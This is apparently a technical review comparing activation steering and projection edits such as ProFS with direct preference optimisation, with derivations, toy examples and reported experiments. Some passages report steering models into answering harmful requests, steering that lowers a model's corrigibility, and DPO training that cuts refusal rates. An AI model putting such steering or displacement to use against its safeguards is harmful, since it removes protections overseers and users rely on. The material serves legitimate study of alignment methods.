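# Activation steering and preference optimisation: how far the two correspond in language models

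## What steering, editing and direct preference optimisation do

Activation steering and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both change how a language model behaves after its initial training. DPO trains the model further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the answer people prefer marked in each pair. This adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the vectors that the model computes while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to them. A related family of methods edits the weights once, using a formula instead of training.

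Both DPO and direct editing reduced toxic language in GPT-2 medium, an early model with 355 million parameters that readily continues some prompts with insults and obscenities. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) used an automatic classifier to measure toxicity on prompts known to trigger toxic text. The original model scored 48.0%. After DPO training on 2,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, it scored 36.4%. Editing the original model instead, using 500 such pairs and no training, lowered the score to 26.8%.

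Both methods used the same kind of data and made the model less toxic. The similar results could be a coincidence, or the edit could be a quicker way to make roughly the same change as training. If so, the theory of DPO also explains why editing works and predicts where it will fail. Otherwise, the two methods may change the inside of the model in quite different ways despite similar test scores.

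### Hidden states and output probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector for each token position, called the hidden state or activation. Each layer adds its output to the vector from the layer below, so the hidden state is a running sum, known as the residual stream. Anything an experimenter adds to this sum at one layer therefore becomes part of the input to every later layer.

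At the top of the stack the model turns the final hidden state $h$ into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Every token $y$ has an output embedding $e_y$, a vector of the same length as $h$. The dot product $e_y \cdot h$ is the token's logit, or raw score, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(e_y \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j \cdot h)}$$

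Here $x$ is the text so far, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}) \cdot h$$

The left-hand side is the preference margin for a pair of one-token answers. It is exactly linear in the final hidden state $h$ and depends on $h$ only through its component along the difference between the two answers' output embeddings. Moving $h$ in that direction raises the odds of $y^+$ over $y^-$.

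This simple picture is limited in two ways. First, the probability of a longer answer is a product of token probabilities, each computed from its own hidden state, and once two answers diverge, their hidden states differ too. Second, most steering is applied at a middle layer, whose output passes through many more nonlinear layers before it reaches the logits.

### Adding a vector and projecting one out

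In its usual form, activation steering replaces a hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, distinguish vectors that come straight out of the model's activations from vectors that gradient descent finds by minimising a loss, which in some recent work is a preference loss. The best-known vector of the extracted kind is the difference of means:

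$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the hidden states at one layer for the wanted and the unwanted example of pair $i$.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built such vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B, one of which matches the behaviour under study. The researchers recorded the hidden state at that letter, averaged the differences within pairs, and added the result at every token position after the user's prompt. The procedure needs only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and no gradients. The conference version lists the first author as Rimsky, so later papers often cite the method as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).

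The effect varies by behaviour. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification by developers), Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83 and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, the probability started at 0.63, and adding or subtracting the vector lowered it slightly, to 0.60 and 0.56. Panickssery and colleagues also found that large multipliers degrade the quality of free-form text, so they limited the multiplier's range.

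The difference of means does solve an optimisation problem, though not DPO's. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it is the vector $v$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^+ - h^- - v \rVert^2$$

the average squared distance between the wanted hidden state and the shifted unwanted one. The proof is short: setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h^+ - h^-]$. No output probability appears in this objective. It rewards closeness between hidden states, whether or not the differences between them have any influence on which answer the model gives.

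A projection edit removes a direction instead of adding one. For a single direction $v$ of length one, it replaces $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, which has no component left along $v$. For several mutually perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the projection matrix is $P = \sum_i v_i v_i^\top$ and the edited state is $(I - P)h$. The same operation can act on weights:

$$W_{\text{edited}} = (I - P)\,W$$

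After the edit, a layer that computed $Wa$ from an input $a$ computes $(I-P)Wa$, so it adds nothing to the residual stream within the chosen subspace, whatever its input. ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues' method for reducing toxicity, makes this change to one weight matrix in the feed-forward part of each layer from the middle of the network upward. The attention parts of those layers keep their original weights, so they can still write into the subspace.

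Addition moves every hidden state by the same amount, while projection moves each state by an amount that depends on its component along $v$. If two states have components 3 and −1, adding $-3v$ changes these to 0 and −4, while projecting out $v$ changes both to 0. A preference loss depends on which end of the direction people prefer, but the projection matrix doesn't contain this information because it is the same for $v$ and $-v$.

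### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward function $r(x, y)$ that scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and then train the model, which this literature calls the policy, to earn high reward without straying far from where it started. Formally, they seek the policy $\pi$ that maximises

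$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

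This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, fix a prompt and substitute the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective. The terms rearrange into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

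Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this argument in a general form and traces the result to statistical physics and control theory, where it was familiar long before language models.

The solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by reading the formula backwards, as an expression for the reward:

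$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences, gives the DPO loss:

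$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Before training it is zero for every answer, and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer in a pair ten times as probable and the rejected answer a tenth as probable, their implicit rewards differ by about 0.46 and the loss on that pair falls to about 0.49. The last two figures assume $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the toxicity experiment above.

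*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines an assumption behind the step from RLHF to DPO. It argues that the two objectives share an optimum only if the reward-optimal policy, $\pi^*$, gives the preferred answer of each pair the higher probability. This condition fails if, for example, the reference model makes the rejected answer a hundred times as probable as the preferred one and the reward difference divided by $\beta$ is 2. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^2$, about 7.4, which leaves the rejected answer about 14 times as probable. How much this matters depends on the labels. If they are noisy draws from the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can take any form, $\pi^*$ still minimises the expected DPO loss. But if each pair has one fixed winner, $\pi^*$ no longer minimises the loss, because the loss on each pair keeps falling as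 the winner's margin grows.

Human preferences may also not fit any single reward function. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that for general preferences the DPO problem still has a unique optimum, but usually there is no closed form for it, only an equation it must satisfy. The exponential solution above therefore reliably describes DPO's optimum only when the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

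The term "DPO objective" is also somewhat loose. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) repeats the derivation with a general prior distribution in place of the reference model, and recovers many published variants of DPO by changing the prior. For example, a prior that penalises long answers yields a length-controlled variant. Anyone who claims that a steering method optimises "something like DPO" therefore has to specify both the reference distribution and the reward.

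### The gradient at the reference model

Gradient descent moves a model against the gradient of its loss, so the first DPO step depends on the gradient at the starting point, where $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Write $m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ for the preference margin and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the same margin under the reference model. The loss then becomes $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}))]$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the chain rule gives

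$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(-\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\right)\nabla_\theta m_\theta\right]$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight on each pair. It approaches one for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong and zero for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. At the reference model the two margins are equal, and every pair has the weight $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. Hence

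$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\Big|_{\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

Uppaal and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a simplified model, but write $\beta$ where it should be $\beta/2$. The error changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

At the first step of DPO, the constant $\beta$ only rescales the gradient, and the reference-model terms do not affect its direction. The update therefore has the same direction as one that simply raises the average preference margin. After that step, DPO begins to weight pairs differently, so the match is no longer exact.

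The calculation is the same whether $\theta$ stands for the weights or for a hidden state. For a pair of one-token answers to the same prompt, the gradient of the margin with respect to the final hidden state is $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, the difference between the answers' output embeddings. Moving the hidden state in this direction lowers the DPO loss fastest. The two methods correspond most closely here, because differentiating a preference loss with respect to a hidden state gives a vector that one could add to that state.

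### Four senses of correspondence

The statement that steering corresponds to DPO can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A steering vector corresponds in direction to DPO when it is parallel to the negative gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the hidden state, evaluated at the reference model. This condition is much stricter than lowering the loss. For sufficiently small changes, any vector with a positive dot product with the negative gradient lowers the loss, and a vector drawn at random with no preferred direction has an even chance of doing so. A parallel vector lowers the loss as fast as possible for its length.

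Correspondence of shift compares a change in weights with a change in activations. If training changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, its output on input $a$ changes by $\Delta W a$. The update acts like a steering vector if $\Delta W a$ is close to the same vector $v$ for all relevant inputs. *MetaSteer* (2026) takes this view when it treats DPO as a baseline for steering. It starts from the linear margin formula for two tokens and approximates the hidden state after DPO as the original hidden state plus a multiple of one direction. This approximation is local and starts from a fixed pair of tokens, so experiments are needed to determine whether a fully trained model behaves this way.

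A third possibility is that the two correspond in objective, meaning that the steered model solves the KL-regularised problem that DPO is meant to solve. Any steered policy $\pi_v$ that assigns some probability to every answer is optimal, by construction, for the reward $r = \beta\log(\pi_v/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The claim is therefore informative only if this reward is also the one behind the human preferences, or at least agrees with those preferences on answers not used to build the vector.

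Finally, the two methods correspond in behaviour if the steered and trained models score similarly on tests. This kind of correspondence is the easiest to measure and the least informative about mechanism. In the GPT-2 experiment, both methods reduced toxicity, but the edit raised perplexity more than DPO did. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 29.7 for the original model, 29.9 after DPO and 32.5 after the edit.

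Some of these properties imply others. If a fixed shift reproduced the trained model's final hidden states on every prompt, and training had left the output embeddings unchanged, the two models would give identical probabilities and so share both objective and behaviour. Agreement in direction guarantees far less, because it concerns only an infinitesimal step from the reference model. DPO takes many steps, and useful steering multipliers can be too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate, as the degraded text in the Llama 2 experiments suggests. Matching test scores imply none of the other three properties, since models with different hidden states can produce equally polite text.

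## The difference of means compared with the direction that lowers a preference loss

Agreement in direction is the strictest kind of correspondence, and it can be calculated. We treat the steering vector as the only trainable parameter, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to it, and compare the result with the difference of means. The derivation below is original to this report, although each step is standard.

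### The DPO gradient with respect to an added vector

We freeze the weights and add one vector $s$ to every hidden state from which the model predicts a token of the answer. The unsteered model, with $s = 0$, is the reference model. We first consider adding $s$ after the final normalisation, a rescaling that most language models apply to the last hidden state before computing logits. Only the output embeddings then lie between $s$ and the logits, so the logit of each token $y$ changes by exactly $e_y \cdot s$, where $e_y$ is the output embedding of $y$.

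Write $h_t$ for the hidden state that predicts $y_t$, the $t$-th token of an answer. The log-probability of the whole answer is

$$\log \pi_s(y \mid x) = \sum_t \left[ e_{y_t} \cdot (h_t + s) - \log \sum_j \exp\left(e_j \cdot (h_t + s)\right) \right]$$

At $s = 0$ the derivative of the second term is the average of all output embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities: $\bar e_t = \sum_j \pi(j \mid x, y_{<t})\, e_j$. This is the model's expected output embedding at that position. Hence

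$$\nabla_s \log \pi_s(y \mid x)\Big|_{s=0} = \sum_t \left(e_{y_t} - \bar e_t\right)$$

A token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to this sum, because its embedding nearly equals the expected one.

At the reference model the DPO gradient is $-\beta/2$ times the average gradient of the preference margin. The direction of steepest descent is therefore

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(e_{y_t^+} - \bar e_t^{\,+}\right) - \sum_t \left(e_{y_t^-} - \bar e_t^{\,-}\right)\right]$$

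and a small vector $s$ changes the loss by about $-\frac{\beta}{2}\, g \cdot s$. For one-token answers to the same prompt, the expected embeddings cancel and leave $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, as in *MetaSteer*. In longer answers, the terms cancel up to and including the expected embedding at the first token where the answers differ. After that point the contexts differ, and so do the expected embeddings.

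Now move the addition to an earlier layer $\ell$. The final state $h_t$ then depends on $s$ through every later layer, and attention also brings in the effect of steered positions before $t$. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $s$ at $s = 0$. The chain rule gives

$$g_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (J_t^+)^\top\left(e_{y_t^+} - \bar e_t^{\,+}\right) - \sum_t (J_t^-)^\top\left(e_{y_t^-} - \bar e_t^{\,-}\right)\right]$$

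The Jacobian depends on the input text, so $g_\ell$ is an average of directions that may differ from one input to the next. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this kind of variation when they switched off single components, such as attention heads, and measured the change in a preference score. Some components raised the score on some inputs and lowered it on others.

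This dependence on the input can also be useful. Suppose the wanted letter in a set of multiple-choice pairs is A half of the time and B the other half. If a fixed vector is added after the final normalisation, it cannot lower the loss to first order, because the average of $e_A - e_B$ and $e_B - e_A$ is zero. Larger vectors cannot lower it either, because any gain in margin on one half of the questions is matched by an equal drop on the other, and the loss function is convex. At a middle layer, the same vector can raise the logit of A on one question and of B on another, because later layers still have to match the content of the answers to their letters.

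### When the two directions agree

The difference of means, $v = \mathbb{E}[h^+ - h^-]$, contains neither output embeddings nor a Jacobian. It is parallel to the descent direction at layer $\ell$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}[h^+ - h^-] = c\, g_\ell \quad \text{for some } c > 0$$

No general property of language models guarantees this equality. The first obstacle is where the hidden states are recorded. A model predicts a one-token answer from the hidden state at the token before it, and this state is identical for both members of a pair with the same prompt. The difference of means at that position is therefore zero, while the DPO gradient usually isn't. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the state at the answer letter itself. In the final layer, the model uses that state to predict the token after the letter.

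State differences and output-embedding differences coincide in one place, before the first layer of models such as GPT-2 that use the same embedding table for input and output. There, the hidden states for two answer tokens at the same position differ by exactly $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$. But a vector added there passes through the whole network, whose Jacobian generally makes the descent direction differ from this embedding difference. After the final normalisation the Jacobian is the identity matrix, but by then the state differences reflect predictions about the next token. In the layers between, the two directions are parallel only if the transposed Jacobians map the embedding differences onto the direction of the average state difference.

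Whether two such vectors are parallel also depends on the coordinates. Doubling the first coordinate of every normalised final state and halving the first coordinate of every output embedding leaves every logit, and therefore every probability, unchanged. If $v$ and $g$ were both $(1, 1)$ before the change, they become $(2, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, which are not parallel, but their dot product is still 2. The sign of $g \cdot v$ determines whether a small step along $v$ lowers the loss. Such a change of coordinates does not affect this sign, so it is a more reliable test than the angle between the vectors.

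Differences between hidden states appear in the DPO gradient with respect to the weights. If a linear layer computes $Wa_t$ from the input $a_t$, the gradient of a log-probability with respect to $W$ is $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$, where the upstream gradient $\delta_t$ is the derivative with respect to the layer's output. The input activations determine which inputs the updated weights respond to, and the upstream gradients determine how the output changes in response. Steering with a difference of means instead uses a difference between activations as the change in the output.

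*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (Huang and Galatolo, 2026) uses this factorisation to run DPO without backpropagation. For each linear layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Huang and Galatolo compute differences between the activations for preferred and rejected answers and extract a few leading directions from them. They then try random weight changes whose input side lies in those directions. The activation differences narrow the search in this way, but the size and sign of each step come from evaluating the DPO loss on either side of the current weights.

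A larger model judged the answers to 500 prompts. The method won 34.6% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 28.6%. A variant that used the activations of both answers without subtracting them won 30.6% and lost 31.6%. In a direct comparison, the method beat this variant 35.4% to 31.8%, about 177 prompts to 159, a gap that chance could easily produce. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that subtracting the activations matters. Huang and Galatolo also found that training was least stable with a single direction per layer, which suggests that one contrast vector leaves out directions that DPO needs.

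### What extraction methods optimise

The squared-distance result of Im and Li holds for any distribution of pairs with finite means. The wanted and unwanted states need not be separable, and the result doesn't show that the vector separates them. The best vector leaves an error of $\mathbb{E}\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2$, which is the total variance of the differences within pairs. If these differences point in many directions, the best single vector may fit most pairs badly.

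Im and Li also relate the difference of means to a classifier. Train a logistic classifier $\sigma(w \cdot h)$ to distinguish wanted from unwanted states, starting from $w = 0$. With $N$ pairs and learning rate $\eta$, the first gradient step gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{4N}\left(\sum_i h_i^+ - \sum_i h_i^-\right)$$

which is parallel to the difference of means. This closely resembles the first step of DPO. Both are logistic losses at their midpoint, where every example has equal weight. But the classifier's trainable parameter is $w$, and the derivative of $w \cdot h$ with respect to $w$ is the hidden state $h$. In steering, the hidden state is what moves, and the derivative of $e_y \cdot h$ with respect to $h$ is the output embedding $e_y$. The two calculations have the same form and give different vectors.

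In Im and Li's experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the difference of means was the most effective vector for all seven behaviours tested with multiple-choice questions. For refusal, steering with it gave the target answer an average probability of 87.5%, compared with 79.2% for the vector from a fully trained classifier and 64.5% for the first principal component of the differences, the direction in which they vary most.

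The results were quite different on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. On these questions, the difference of means lowered the target's probability for every behaviour, by 6.6 to 53.3 percentage points, while the classifier vector raised it for every behaviour. The squared-distance objective helps explain this, since it has no term for shifting states that are already wanted. The DPO loss has a term for every pair, whichever answer the model favours at the start, and that term rises if the pair's margin falls.

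*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes steering with the same vector as gradient ascent on a score. The score of an activation $x$ is its average similarity to the wanted examples minus its average similarity to the unwanted ones, where a kernel function measures similarity. If the kernel is the dot product, the score is $v \cdot x$ and its gradient is $v$ everywhere.

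We learn little from this alone, because every vector $u$ is the gradient of the linear score $u \cdot x$. The more informative result concerns the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. In the linear case, the difference of means $v$ points in the direction along which the two samples' average activations lie furthest apart.

If the wanted states form two clusters on opposite sides of the unwanted ones, the two averages can coincide, which makes $v = 0$ even though the groups are easy to tell apart. Abdullaev and colleagues replace the dot product with a Gaussian kernel, whose gradient moves each activation towards nearby wanted examples and away from nearby unwanted ones. In tests that steered models into answering harmful requests, this method succeeded more often than plain vector addition on Gemma and Qwen models and about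 as often on Llama.

A third account, by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, starts from a differential equation. Let an activation $a$ move continuously according to $\dot a = u(a)$. Adding $T\,u(a)$ in one go is then a single Euler step, the simplest numerical approximation to this motion. For $u$, Zhao and colleagues take the gradient of a barrier function $b(a)$, a tool from control theory that is positive in the desirable region and negative outside it. For methods that compare wanted and unwanted activations, the function is the log-density ratio

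$$b(a) = \log \frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the densities of the two groups. If both are Gaussian with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the identity matrix as covariance, then

$$\nabla b(a) = -(a - \mu_+) + (a - \mu_-) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

and the difference of means is exactly the gradient. With any other shared covariance $\Sigma$, the same calculation gives $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. Suppose the means differ by $(1, 1)$, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 0.25. The gradient is then $(0.25, 4)$, about 41 degrees away from the difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates what such geometry can look like: the two groups overlap considerably along the difference-of-means line, yet a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

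Zhao and colleagues' framework also covers methods that score an activation by the output it is likely to produce. If the score is the model's own average preference margin, its gradient is the DPO descent direction derived above. The difference of means and the DPO direction therefore both fit the framework, as gradients of different functions. With equal numbers of wanted and unwanted examples, Bayes' rule makes the density ratio equal to the odds that a state came from a wanted example, while the preference margin gives the log-odds that the model will produce the wanted answer. The two gradients can point in different directions because a state can contain clear evidence of its origin in a direction that later layers hardly use.

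The two directions therefore agree whenever the two groups of example activations are Gaussian and share a covariance with equal variance in every direction, and the preference margin increases fastest in the same direction as the log-density ratio. One can check the first condition from the activations alone, but the second depends on how the rest of the model responds to them.

ODESteer estimates the density ratio with nonlinear features and takes many small steps, recomputing the direction at each one. Zhao and colleagues report that it improves on earlier steering methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and by 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. These gains suggest that following the density ratio more closely produces better answers, but they don't show that the ratio's gradient resembles the gradient of a preference loss.

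### Equal loss, different probabilities

Two vectors that lower the DPO loss by the same amount can produce very different models. In the following example, which is also this reference's own, a vocabulary has three tokens with output embeddings $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (-1, 0)$ and $C = (0, 1)$. The hidden state is $(0, 0)$, so each token starts with a probability of one third. People prefer A to B, and $\beta = 0.1$.

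| Added vector | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Margin of A over B | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.693 |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.644 |
| $(0.5, 1)$ | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.644 |
| $(0.5, -1)$ | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.644 |

The margin is twice the first coordinate of the hidden state, so the descent direction $g$ is $(2, 0)$, and only $(0.5, 0)$ is parallel to it. Adding $(0.5, 1)$ lowers the loss as much as adding $(0.5, 0)$, because the second coordinate does not affect the margin, but it gives most of the probability to C, a token that appears in no preference pair. The component perpendicular to $g$ can also help, as in the last row. A difference of means will usually have such a component, because it is not constructed to be parallel to $g$.

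The effect also depends on the steering strength. At half strength, $(0.25, 0.5)$ raises the probability of A slightly, to 0.35. At full strength the probability falls to just below its starting value, and at double strength it falls to 0.26, although the DPO loss decreases throughout. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses how next-token probabilities change with the multiplier and identifies a more favourable pattern, in which the probabilities of off-target tokens start to fall while those of target tokens are still rising. In the example, C gains more than A because its embedding has the larger dot product with the added vector.

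DPO training has the same freedom. The preference loss often falls even though the average log-probability of the preferred answers also falls, because that of the rejected answers falls more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

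DPO can make a preferred answer less likely even when the answers are short and no training examples conflict. In one experiment, researchers gave OLMo-1B, a small open model, a round of ordinary training on the preferred tokens, then used DPO to train it to prefer "No" to "Never". Each run used a single prompt and one-token answers. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

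To explain it, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden states themselves as trainable parameters, together with the output embeddings. This simplification brings DPO very close to steering. For a single pair of one-token answers, training moves the hidden state along $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$. The log-probability of any other token $z$ then changes at a rate proportional to

$$e_z \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

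plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. A steering vector in this direction, added after the final normalisation, has the same effect on them. The preferred token is more likely to lose probability when its embedding is similar to the rejected token's, and when other probable tokens have embeddings that point along the difference.

A small change to the example shows that even the steepest descent direction can cause displacement. If B's embedding is moved to $(1, -1)$, it becomes more similar to A's, and the descent direction becomes $(0, 1)$, which is also C's embedding. Adding $(0, 1)$ again gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.644, but the probability of A falls from 0.33 to 0.24 and that of C rises to 0.67. Steering can be worse than training in this respect because it leaves the output embeddings unchanged. Training also adds a multiple of the hidden state to the preferred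 token's output embedding and subtracts one from the rejected token's, which raises the preferred token's logit and so counteracts displacement.

For longer answers, the analysis leads to a score that depends only on hidden states. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the final hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

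$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2 = -H^+ \cdot (H^+ - H^-)$$

The second form rearranges the definition and contains a difference between the states of preferred and rejected answers, much like the difference that extraction methods use to build their vectors. In this theory, this difference helps to predict whether the preferred answer will lose probability, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, where each group had a different score. In every model, groups with higher scores had larger falls, while simpler measures of similarity between answers had no such relationship.

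Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as preferable to compliance, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the rejected answer was also a refusal. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall.

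*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) expands a single DPO step to first order. If $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, the rejected answer's probability changes in proportion to $q^+ \cdot q^- - \lVert q^- \rVert^2$. The same algebra gives $\lVert q^+ \rVert^2 - q^+ \cdot q^-$ for the preferred answer, so its probability falls when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is sufficiently longer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair also raised the likelihood of answers similar in meaning to those in the pair, and suggests this effect as a possible cause of displacement.

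*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) attributes displacement partly to the KL penalty. Replacing that penalty with another divergence, defined by a function $f$ of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives a different preference loss. Standard DPO uses $f(t) = t \log t$, which has its minimum at $t \approx 0.37$. The paper's theory predicts that a minimum below one tends to lower the probabilities of both answers in the training pairs. Its alternative, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$, so it should be less prone to displacement.

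Another remedy is to add a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, this also prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate further. For an added steering vector and a one-token answer, the term contributes $e_{y^+} - \bar e$ to the descent direction. In the modified example, this is $(1/3, 0)$, which raises the logits of A and B equally and leaves that of C unchanged. The probability of A therefore rises, while the margin between A and B stays the same.

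## The derivation of ProFS as a denoised DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues make the most direct claim that an edit without training approximates DPO. They describe their projection edit, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), as "conceptually similar to a *denoised* version of a single DPO step". In a later online explanation, they make the claim more strongly, calling ProFS a "denoised, closed-form variant of a single DPO step".

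The argument combines a statistical model of hidden states, from which ProFS recovers a toxic subspace, with a simplified language model whose first DPO gradient contains the same subspace. The checks on this argument below are original to this reference.

### The algorithm

ProFS starts from pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. For each layer that it edits, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the model on both texts of every pair and record the hidden states at the last token, $h_i^{\text{tox}}$ and $h_i^{\text{non}}$, each a vector of length $D$.
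2. Stack the $N$ differences $h_i^{\text{tox}} - h_i^{\text{non}}$ as the rows of a matrix $T^0$.
3. Average the non-toxic hidden states to get the corpus mean $\mu$, and remove each row's component along it: $T = T^0\left(I - \mu\mu^\top / \lVert\mu\rVert^2\right)$.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) $T = U\Sigma V^\top$ and keep the first $k$ columns of $V$. These are the $k$ perpendicular directions that account for most of the squared length of the rows.
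5. Form the projection matrix $P$ from these columns and replace the weight matrix $W$ with $(I - P)W$.

Here $W$ is the MLP-value matrix, the second of the two matrices in a layer's feed-forward part, which in GPT-2 is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The output of $W$ is added to the residual stream.

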